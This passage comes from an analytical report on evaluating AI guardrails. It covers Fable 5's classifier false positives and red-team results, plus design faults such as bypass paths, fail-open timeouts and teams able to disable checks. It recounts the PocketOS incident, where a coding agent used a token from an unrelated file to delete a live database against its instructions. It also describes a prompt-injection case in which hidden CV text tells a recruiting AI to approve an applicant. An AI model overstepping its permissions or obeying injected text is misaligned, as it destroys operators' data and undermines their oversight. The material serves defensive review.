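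Stopping at zero also gives a lot of power to whoever measures capability gain. People who report bypasses tend to demonstrate them on easy, safe tasks, so a developer that tests only those examples will usually find that weaker models can do them too. The measurement should cover the hardest tasks the bypass can unlock, and someone other than the developer should make it.

### Under 5%, or 36%?

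At launch, Anthropic said the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an outside study with no named author, put 120 multiple-choice questions from a standard academic test to Fable 5, and the guardrail blocked 43 of them (36%). Opus 4.8 answered all 120.

Both figures can be correct. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* used 15 questions from each of eight subjects. The guardrail blocked all 15 on high-school biology, 11 on virology, 9 on chemistry and 8 on medicine, but none of the 60 on mathematics, philosophy, econometrics and computer security. It therefore blocked 72% of the life-science and chemistry questions, and the overall rate was 36% because those subjects made up half the sample.

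At the same rates, a company where 3% of questions concern these subjects would lose about 2% of its questions, while a medical school where 90% do would lose about 65%. Anthropic's average is fairly accurate for the company but would be very misleading for the medical school.

The two figures also use different units, sessions and requests, and a session can contain many requests. If every session had 20 requests and the safeguards stopped a single request in 5% of sessions, they would have stopped only 0.25% of all requests. Anthropic's figure includes correct blocks, so it isn't a false-positive rate.

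Anthropic had chosen to block nearly all biology at launch, so the classifier was working as intended when it blocked a question about natural selection in giraffes. A teacher would call that an obvious false positive. In an auditor's terms, the guardrail may have been operating as described, and the teacher's complaint was about its design.

The outside test is small, and it used the first 15 questions in each subject instead of a random selection. None of the 15 computer-security questions was blocked, which is consistent with a true block rate of up to about 18%. The test also found something a block rate would not show: in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, blocks appeared as errors instead of answers from the weaker model. Such an error can stop a longer automated job, so a customer needs to check how blocks appear in the product it uses.

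### How the false positives fell

Anthropic said the new classifier in the July repair flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but did not say how much more often. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* noted that users had already found the first release too restrictive. Within days of the model's return, some users complained of blocked biology questions and tighter limits on coding.

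In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules behind the biology classifier and retrained it. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that this reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's own testing. People could now get help with lab results, symptoms and schoolwork, though the guardrail still rerouted questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design.

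Fallbacks can drop because a guardrail flags fewer harmless requests or because it misses more dangerous ones. Suppose a guardrail reroutes 1,000 requests, 990 harmless and 10 dangerous. If a new version reroutes only 150 of them, those could include all 10 dangerous requests or none. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and sensitive research content, but it gives no figure for misses.

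Fable 5.1 replaced Fable 5 on 1 September and brought another improvement. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard’* reports 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) more cautiously reports roughly 60% fewer interventions per session for some users. It also mentions 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions, but that probably refers to August's improvement rather than a further cut.

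Part of the 60% cut in blocks came from a change in the rules. ITPro quotes Anthropic's explanation that customers may now use the model to discover software vulnerabilities, though not to develop exploits for them. Suppose Fable 5 had blocked 100 of a team's cybersecurity requests, and 40 of those were attempts to find vulnerabilities. Permitting them would reduce the blocks to 60 without any improvement in the classifier. The classifier would then have to stop blocking only 20 of the other 60 to reach a 60% cut. Anthropic does not publish the real split.

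The classifier also improved. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report on Fable 5.1, includes a test on defensive work that the rules were always intended to allow, such as repairing known flaws and responding to attacks. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly less of this work than Fable 5, but still more than Claude Opus 5, another Anthropic model.

The bypass reported in the June episode had mostly unlocked finding vulnerabilities. Less than three months after the suspension, Anthropic changed its rules to let every customer do this in source code. Such a request can no longer count as a false positive when the guardrail blocks it by policy, or as a miss when the guardrail lets it through. Anyone comparing the two versions should therefore score both against the same rules.

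### Were misses published too?

Anthropic published several test results on misses with Fable 5.1, but no estimate of how many harmful requests get through in live use.

The classifiers got a perfect score on Anthropic's internal set of harmful cybersecurity examples. This is reassuring, but the set can no longer distinguish a good classifier from a better one. Anthropic also ran an adaptive test, in which an AI attacker could make up to 400 calls to the model and return to an earlier point after a block. Fable 5.1 resisted about as well as Fable 5. This is the most useful result for judging the fall in false positives, because it suggests that Anthropic reduced them without weakening the defence against determined attackers.

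Outside firms that Anthropic commissioned found few weaknesses. Anthropic reports that Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests without getting a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions, its testers got one by also using a less capable model, which supplied the critical steps. 10a Labs sent over 6,700 prompts and got nothing it could turn into a weapon. An automated attacker from Gray Swan obtained useful information on 2 of 100 questions that could serve either attack or defence, and on none of 100 harmful ones. Even with no successes in 100, the true rate for similar harmful questions could be as high as about 3%.

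The system card reports the firms' hours, attempts and partial successes, so this is much better evidence than the summary of CAISI's opinion in June. But it covers only testers' attempts, not what Fable's users do. Anthropic's launch policy was to keep all Fable traffic for 30 days to investigate bypasses. It therefore had the data to estimate what the classifiers missed in live traffic by sampling the requests they let through, as the bank plans to do.

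### What customers needed on 12 June

Companies in finance, health care and critical infrastructure lost systems they used in daily operations, without notice, according to the Miami Herald. Even a company whose own guardrail was flawless could have lost its assistant, because the model it ran on was no longer available. If the bank had built its assistant on Fable 5 and had no alternative, 19 days of refused requests at £5 each would have cost it about £95 million.

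The quickest remedy was to switch to another model from the same supplier. Anthropic's other models kept running, so a customer that had already tested its assistant on Opus 4.8 could have switched that evening. Any change of model requires testing first, so the bank should run its fixed test list on the replacement every time it retests the main model. It should also send the replacement a small share of live traffic to confirm that the connection works.

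A second supplier protects against an order or a failure that affects the first supplier as a whole. Buying Fable 5 through a different cloud provider would not have helped, because Anthropic withdrew the model everywhere. Customers of Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds also got it back later than Anthropic's direct customers. The second supplier's newest model might not have been available either, given the limits on GPT-5.6. An older model already in general use is a safer reserve, even if it is less capable.

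The risk continued after July because Lutnick reserved the right in his letter to reimpose the licensing requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, according to The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls*. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), advises companies to consider whether they need controls that check AI users' nationality. A bank may already know its customers' nationalities, but that would help only if the supplier could restore access for only some users.

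Anthropic learned of the shutdown only that afternoon, so no contract could have given customers 30 days' notice. A contract can require the supplier to alert customers within minutes of a suspension, and the bank's five-minute test requests would reveal an outage even if the alert never came. Customers also needed to be told what had changed when the model returned. It had the same name on 1 July as on 12 June, but its coding classifier was stricter, and a software team that switched back without retesting would have discovered this when its ordinary work started being blocked.

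## Which design features should lead a reviewer to reject a guardrail?

A reviewer should reject some guardrails because of how they fit into the surrounding system, even before measuring their miss rate. A detector might catch 99% of test violations and still protect nobody if the mobile app never sends it any messages. A good test score does not make up for this flaw, which auditors would call a failure of design effectiveness.

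Nine faults of this kind are worth looking for. A reviewer can find most of them in a few days with a test copy of the system and an engineer willing to break things in it. A fault that is tolerable in an assistant that gives out branch opening hours can be unacceptable in one that makes payments.

### A rule that exists only as an instruction

The easiest way to stop an assistant from doing something is to tell it not to. The bank could add "Never send money without the account holder's authorisation" to the assistant's written instructions, and the model would usually comply, but nothing outside the model would enforce the rule.

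On 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental firms (Live Science, *'I violated every principle I was given'*). Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* gives the founder's account. The agent, Cursor running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a practice copy of the company's software when it ran into a login problem. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data. It found a token, a kind of password for software, in a file unrelated to the task and used it to send a single delete command. Railway's system did not require confirmation. The deletion took nine seconds and also removed the backups that Railway kept in the same volume.

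The agent's instructions told it never to run destructive or irreversible commands unless the user asked for them. Read literally, the rule covered only commands in git, a tool for managing versions of code, and the agent deleted the data without using git. A careful employee would have understood that the rule applied anyway, but nobody can be sure in advance that a model will. Crane concludes that such instructions are "advisory, not enforcing".

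Crane was angry with his suppliers when he wrote this, but Railway confirms the main facts. Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says that the agent used a token it found on the customer's machine, and that the volume disappeared immediately with no way to undo the command. The case provides less evidence about Cursor's own guardrails, because Crane quotes Cursor's claim that they can stop destructive commands but does not say whether anyone had switched them on or whether this command ever reached them.

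Instructions are even weaker when someone is trying to deceive the model. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains why by comparing prompt injection with an older attack on databases. Programmers largely solved the older problem by making databases treat commands and stored data differently. A language model has no such separation, because it only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far. In his example, a job applicant hides a sentence in a CV telling the recruiter's AI to approve it for interview. The model receives the recruiter's instructions and the applicant's as the same kind of text.

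The reviewer can test for this fault without the model. An engineer sends a test copy of the payment system the command that a completely deceived assistant would send. If the dummy money moves, nothing outside the model was preventing the transfer. PocketOS could have discovered its problem by running this kind of test on an empty volume.

The fix is to enforce the rule in the software that carries out the action. For example, the payment system could wait for the customer to approve each new payee in the banking app, where the assistant can't give the approval itself. The instruction can stay, since it reduces the number of bad requests that reach the payment system.

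### Permissions broader than the job

The PocketOS agent could delete the database only because its token allowed it to. Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses. He says he had no warning that it could also delete live data, and that Railway's tokens could not be narrowed. Abdelwahab says Railway did offer tokens limited to a single project or environment, but the set-up process did not make the choice obvious, and the easiest route produced a token with access to the whole account. Both may be partly right, because a token for one project is narrower than one for the whole account but can still do much more than change web addresses.

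When a system has permissions it doesn't need, its guardrail has to catch every misuse of them. The bank's design has this fault too, because its assistant's login can open every customer's account. If 90 people a day try to see someone else's account, a guardrail that performs exactly as claimed will let four or five succeed, while a narrower login would stop all 90.

Official guidance puts great weight on this. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is joint advice from cyber-security agencies in Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, including the NCSC and the US agency CISA. It offers expert advice but no test results. In one of its invented scenarios, a purchasing agent has broad access to a company's finances, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, inherits the agent's powers,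 and approves payments without setting off an alert.

Security specialists call a program in this position a "confused deputy", because someone without authority has tricked it into using its own. David C argues that language models are "inherently confusable", so designers should limit what a deceived model can do. He recommends giving a model that reads someone's material no more power than that person has, a rule he found in an online discussion. At the bank, an assistant that had just opened a stranger's invoice could do only what a stranger could do. Applied strictly, the rule would stop the assistant from paying any invoice, which customers might want it to do. Having the customer approve the payment in the app would keep most of the convenience.

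The reviewer should list every tool the assistant can use and work out the most a fraudster could do in an hour with direct control of each one. David C treats this as the true measure of the damage a successful attack could do. The reviewer can also withdraw a test customer's access halfway through a conversation. If the assistant can still open the account, the system is checking permissions only at the start, a weakness that also appears in one of the agencies' scenarios.

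The fix is to narrow the login's access, cap the amount the assistant can send in an hour, and check permissions at every request. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum*, a standard for Australian government bodies, adds that agents should not be able to give themselves more access.

### Paths that avoid the check

A guardrail can't stop what it never sees. These are the paths most likely to avoid the bank's check:

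| Path | How it avoids the check | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tool call** | The guardrail reads messages and replies, but not the command that sends the money | Make a dummy payment with every tool and look for each one in the guardrail's log |
| **Retrieved document** | The guardrail reads the customer's message, but not the invoice the assistant opens | Put a known violation in a test document and see whether the log records a check |
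| **Another language** | The detector learned mostly from English | Have fluent speakers send the seeded violations |
| **Text already on the screen** | The reply appears word by word, and the guardrail reads it only at the end | Ask for a dummy customer's balance and record the screen |

The last path is easy to overlook because the log records a successful block even when the customer has seen the balance. If the balance is the twelfth word of a 200-word reply, the customer will probably have read it before the guardrail blocks the reply and the app deletes it. The bank can hold each reply until the check finishes, which makes customers wait, or release it one sentence at a time after checking each sentence together with those before it.

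The agencies recommend controls wherever information enters or leaves the system, including at tool calls. A supplier's evidence may cover much less. Pal and colleagues, for instance, assumed that attackers could not tamper with the documents, memory or tools that Uber's agents use. That limit is clear and reasonable for their study, but the bank's claim covers instructions hidden in documents, so the bank would need other evidence for those. Microsoft warns that differences in configuration and application design can affect how its filter behaves, and tells customers to do their own testing.

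A reviewer can find unlisted paths around the guardrail, which tests of known paths would miss, by comparing completed actions with the guardrail's log. If the ledger shows 100,000 payments by the assistant yesterday and the log has checks for only 99,400 of them, 600 bypassed the guardrail. Examining those 600 payments should reveal which path they took.

The best repair is to put the check where all the paths meet. If the payment system refuses any payment without a fresh approval from the guardrail, a payment sent through a forgotten path will fail, and someone will notice the complaint. Some paths, such as an agent run by another company, may be outside the bank's control. The Digital Transformation Agency expects government bodies to monitor those too, and a bank that can't do so should not connect them to anything that moves money.

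### Failing open without anyone knowing

Suppose that the bank's guardrail times out on 1% of requests and the system lets those requests through. Every day, 10,000 requests go unchecked.

If timeouts happen at random, about one of those requests is a violation. The guardrail checks the other 99 violations and misses about five, so the bank misses about six a day instead of five. That lowers the catch rate to 94%, below the 95% that the bank claims. But timeouts may not be random, because long messages usually take longer to check. If 20 of the day's violations came in messages long enough to time out, the bank would miss 24.

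The reviewer can expose this fault by disconnecting the detector in a test copy, sending a seeded violation, and checking what the customer sees, whether an alarm reaches anyone, and what the log records. The log should not list an unchecked request as "allowed". The reviewer should then repeat the test with a slow detector, because engineers often write separate code for the two cases.

A repaired system records a request as "unchecked" when the check times out, raises an alarm when unchecked requests exceed a set level, and has a deliberate rule for each kind of request. Retrying the check would reduce 10,000 unchecked requests to about 100 if timeouts were independent, but it would help little when the detector is overloaded or the message is too long. Blocking every unchecked request, known as failing closed, would turn away 10,000 customers a day and cost about £50,000. If payments are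 a tenth of the traffic, failing closed only for payments would cost about £5,000.

The agencies recommend that agents stop and refer the matter to a person when they are uncertain. This is a sensible default for actions, but it can be dangerous when someone urgently needs information. For example, a hospital assistant might help nurses look up antidote doses, with a guardrail that prevents it from revealing other patients' records. If the detector breaks, the guardrail should fail open, because a patient could die if an answer is blocked, while an unchecked answer might show a name to a nurse who already has a duty of confidentiality. At the bank, a customer reporting that someone is emptying her mother's account should likewise at least get instructions for freezing it.

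A reviewer should accept failing open in such cases if a named person has chosen it and written down why, staff learn of each outage as it happens, and the system checks the missed requests afterwards.

### Layers with the same blind spots

Suppliers often answer doubts about one guardrail by adding another. If two layers each miss 10% of violations, it is tempting to multiply the rates and claim that only 1% get past both. The multiplication is correct only if the layers fail independently. Of 1,000 violations, the results might be:

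| | Layers fail independently | Layers share blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| **Missed by the first layer** | 100 | 100 |
| **Of those, also missed by the second** | 10 | 50 |
| **Share that gets past both** | 1% | 5% |

In the right-hand column, the second layer misses half of what the first one misses, and five times as many violations get through. The second layer could still miss only 10% of violations when tested alone, so you can't tell from separate test reports which column applies.

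Layers are likely to miss the same problems if they use the same underlying model or were trained on the same examples. For instance, the agencies suggest using a second agent to check new tasks against policy, but if both agents run on the same model, the same wording may well mislead both. Products sold under different names may also contain the same model, so the reviewer should ask each supplier which model its detector is built on.

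Wrongful blocks, by contrast, mostly add up across layers. A second layer that wrongly blocks a different 1% of legitimate requests turns away another 10,000 customers a day, which costs £50,000 at £5 each. If the first layer misses 10% of violations, 10 get through each day, at £5,000 each. The second layer would save £45,000 a day if it is fully independent and stops nine of them, or £25,000 if it stops only five. At these prices, it isn't worth adding in either case. To pay for itself, it would need to add fewer than 9,000 wrongful blocks a day in the first case and fewer than 5,000 in the second.

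The bank can measure the overlap by running the same 300 violations through both layers and counting those that both miss. If each layer misses 30 and their misses are independent, about three violations should get past both. If 15 did, the second layer would be catching only half of the violations that the first misses, compared with 90% of the full set.

Adding a layer that works differently is usually a better repair than adding another detector. The agencies recommend combining several kinds of check, from fixed rules to detection of unusual behaviour. For example, a £500 daily limit on payments to new payees applies regardless of how the customer's message is worded.

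A tool that can do little harm may not need a second layer. Suppose a museum's assistant answers questions about tickets and opening times from a public web page, and a single check rejects questions on other subjects. If the check fails, a visitor might get a silly poem or the wrong closing time. Adding layers would cost more than those mistakes and would turn away more visitors. Guidance from the Digital Transformation Agency (2026) allows for this, recognising that different uses need different levels of control.

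### The constrained team can switch it off

When the guardrail wrongly blocks something, the people who build the assistant face a complaint or a missed target. If they can also switch off the guardrail, it constrains them only while they agree with it. Under the bank's written procedure, only the retail banking executive may run the assistant without its guardrail. But if a developer can do so with an ordinary login, the procedure is another instruction that nothing enforces.

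Switching the guardrail off is the most visible way to disable it, but a developer could also exempt a group of customers, soften the policy wording, or raise the threshold from 0.70 to 0.95. The bank's five-minute test uses a blatant violation that might score 0.99, so the test would still pass after the threshold change.

A reviewer can ask a team member to try each of these in a test copy, using their normal access, and time how long it takes someone outside the team to notice. If nobody has noticed by the next day, the guardrail fails the test.

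AI agents may need the same restrictions as the team. Many programming teams now use agents that can read and change files, and the PocketOS agent used a token from a file it had no reason to open. If such an agent can edit the files that contain the guardrail's settings, it could change those settings while trying to fix something else. The agencies recommend constraints that agents can't override, and they want people, not the agent, to decide which actions need human approval.

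The bank can fix this by keeping the guardrail's settings behind a separate login and requiring approval from someone outside the team for any change that weakens it. For emergencies, it can allow an exemption that alerts the reviewer immediately and expires automatically after an hour. A company with four employees may not have anyone outside the team, but it can at least send every change to the director automatically.

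### Decisions that nobody can reconstruct

If the log doesn't show what the guardrail did and which version did it, the bank can't tell a bad request that the guardrail checked and missed from one that skipped the check. It also can't search for other victims or prove that the control worked throughout the period the bank says it did.

The stored command and the token it used are much better evidence of what happened in the PocketOS deletion than the agent's own explanation, which may be accurate but isn't a record of events. When Crane asked the agent why it had done it, the agent wrote that it had guessed instead of checking and had broken every principle it was given. Crane and many headline writers called this a confession. Live Science cautions that such systems produce text from patterns in their training and in the conversation, and that they can write what seems likely to please the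 user.

The same caution applies to the reasoning an agent records as it works. The Digital Transformation Agency asks for auditable reasoning logs to support human review. These logs can help an investigator decide where to look, but the investigator still needs to check each step against the agent's actions.

To test the records, the reviewer can pick 20 decisions at random from the past three months, including some requests that the guardrail allowed. The owner should produce the full log entry for each, including the versions in use. Where the bank has kept the text, an engineer should be able to rerun it through the same version of the detector and get the same result, or close to it. If nobody can explain three or four of the decisions, the fault affects a large share of the log.

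The log should also record who made the request. In the agencies' purchasing scenario, the attacker's payments look legitimate in the records because a trusted agent made them. Agents should not be able to write to the logs, and the agencies advise requiring a person to approve any request to delete log entries before it goes ahead. David C suggests also recording failed tool calls, since an attacker will usually need several attempts and the failures may be the first sign of an attack.

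Fixing the logs can't recover decisions that the system never recorded. The bank should therefore test its logs in a trial, when a failure would leave fewer decisions unrecorded.

### No tested way to stop or undo

The command that deleted PocketOS's database needed a delay or an undo. It finished in nine seconds, too fast for anyone to react with an off switch.

Railway already had an undo for volumes that a person deleted through its website, and the data stayed recoverable for 48 hours. Deletions made by software commands had no such protection until after the incident, when Railway extended the undo to them, as its *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) describes. The reviewer should therefore test the undo on every path too.

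PocketOS eventually got its data back because Railway kept disaster-recovery copies at another site. But Crane hadn't known whether those copies could help. He had restored a three-month-old backup and spent a Saturday helping car-rental firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails while their customers arrived to collect cars. Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026) reports an outage of more than 30 hours. An owner who has never tested a recovery plan can't promise that it will work.

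Stopping an agent quickly still matters because, as Abdelwahab observes, an agent that makes an error tends to keep going and sometimes makes things worse. Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata, an engineer quoted by TechTarget, raises the same concern.

To test all three protections, the bank uses them in a realistic copy of the system. The duty engineer stops the assistant in the middle of a task, and the reviewer checks that payments already in the queue stop too. The engineer then restores the previous version of the guardrail and reruns the seeded tests. Finally, the bank sends a busy hour's traffic to the fallback to check whether it can handle the load. If anyone says a test is too dangerous to run, the bank can't rely on that protection in an emergency.

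If an action can't be undone, the bank can repair the design by adding a delay. It might hold each payment to a new payee for a few hours and alert the account holder, who could cancel it. Customers in a hurry could use the ordinary app. A delay can't protect account details, because the bank can't take back a balance once someone has read it, so the bank has to rely on narrower permissions there.

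### A detector that changes without notice

Every test result describes a particular version of the detector. If the supplier can replace that version overnight, the bank may be relying on evidence about a product it no longer uses.

The reviewer should ask the owner which version of the guardrail is running today, when it last changed, and how the bank found out. "It updates automatically" is a poor answer here, although it is common for ordinary software. The bank can check for changes by replaying the same 300 test requests every day and comparing the scores as well as the decisions. Suppose a group of requests that used to score about 0.90 now scores about 0.75. The guardrail still blocks all of them at a threshold of 0.70, so its measured catch rate is unchanged, but the detector has probably changed and many real violations may now score below the threshold.

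The contract should require notice of changes and give the bank the right to keep the old version, which would fix the fault. If the contract lacks those terms, the bank should at least suspend payments when the scores shift without explanation.

### Refusal or conditional approval

A reviewer who refused every system with any of these faults would approve very little, and one who treated them all as paperwork would approve the next PocketOS. The decision should depend on how much harm a failure could do, whether the bank could undo it, and whether another measure could limit the risk until the repair is ready. For the bank's assistant and the museum's, the verdicts might be:

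| Fault | Bank payments and account details | Museum information |
|---|---|---|
| **Rule exists only as an instruction** | Refuse | Approve |
| **Permissions broader than the job** | Refuse | Refuse |
| **A path avoids the check** | Refuse, unless the bank closes that path | Approve |
| **Fails open without anyone knowing** | Refuse | Approve, with an alarm within a month |
| **No tested stop, rollback or fallback** | Refuse | Approve once someone has tested the off switch |
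| **Constrained team can switch it off** | Conditional: instant alerts to the reviewer now, separate logins within 30 days | Approve |
| **Decisions can't be reconstructed** | Conditional: a trial of payments under £100, with no access to account details | Approve |
| **Layers share blind spots** | Conditional: the claim uses the measured rate for both layers together | Approve |
| **Supplier can change the detector unannounced** | Conditional: daily replay, with payments off if scores shift | Approve |

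Broad permissions are grounds for rejection even at the museum. An assistant that answers questions about opening times is no longer low-stakes if its login can also issue refunds or read the members' database.

For the bank, missing guardrail records lead to a different verdict for payments than for account details. The ledger records every payment even if the guardrail's log doesn't, and the bank can refund a customer who loses £100. It has no comparable way to discover or undo an improper disclosure of account details.

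A combination of faults can justify rejecting a guardrail even if each fault would be tolerable alone. For example, if developers can switch off the guardrail and the log doesn't record it, nobody may find out that it was off. A supplier's unannounced change is much more serious if the bank can't go back to the old version.

A conditional approval needs a person responsible for each repair, a test the repair must pass, and a date on which the feature switches off automatically if the repair hasn't passed. Without the automatic switch-off, the bank would have to decide to withdraw a service customers already use, so the temporary approval would probably become permanent.

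The bank can launch part of the assistant while a reviewer rejects the rest. This reduces the harm from strict reviews, which can delay useful systems and, for example, leave customers waiting on the phone for answers the assistant could have given in seconds. If 100,000 of the bank's daily requests are payments and 300,000 concern account details, refusing those two functions still lets the assistant answer the other 600,000. To launch without the two functions, the bank would have to remove the login that opens customers' accounts as well as hide the features. It could then add account questions when a narrower login is ready, and payments after that.

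The agencies would be stricter. They advise organisations to use AI agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which would rule out the bank's payments for now. But they wrote mainly for governments, critical infrastructure and industry, and their document also describes human approval for high-impact actions, which implies that some of these actions can be controlled. A bank that has customers approve each new payee, caps the amounts and can reverse mistakes has a reasonable case for letting an agent make payments despite the general advice. If the bank can't accept the losses that remain after those repairs, this may not be a good use for a language model, as David C concludes, and customers can keep making payments in the ordinary app.
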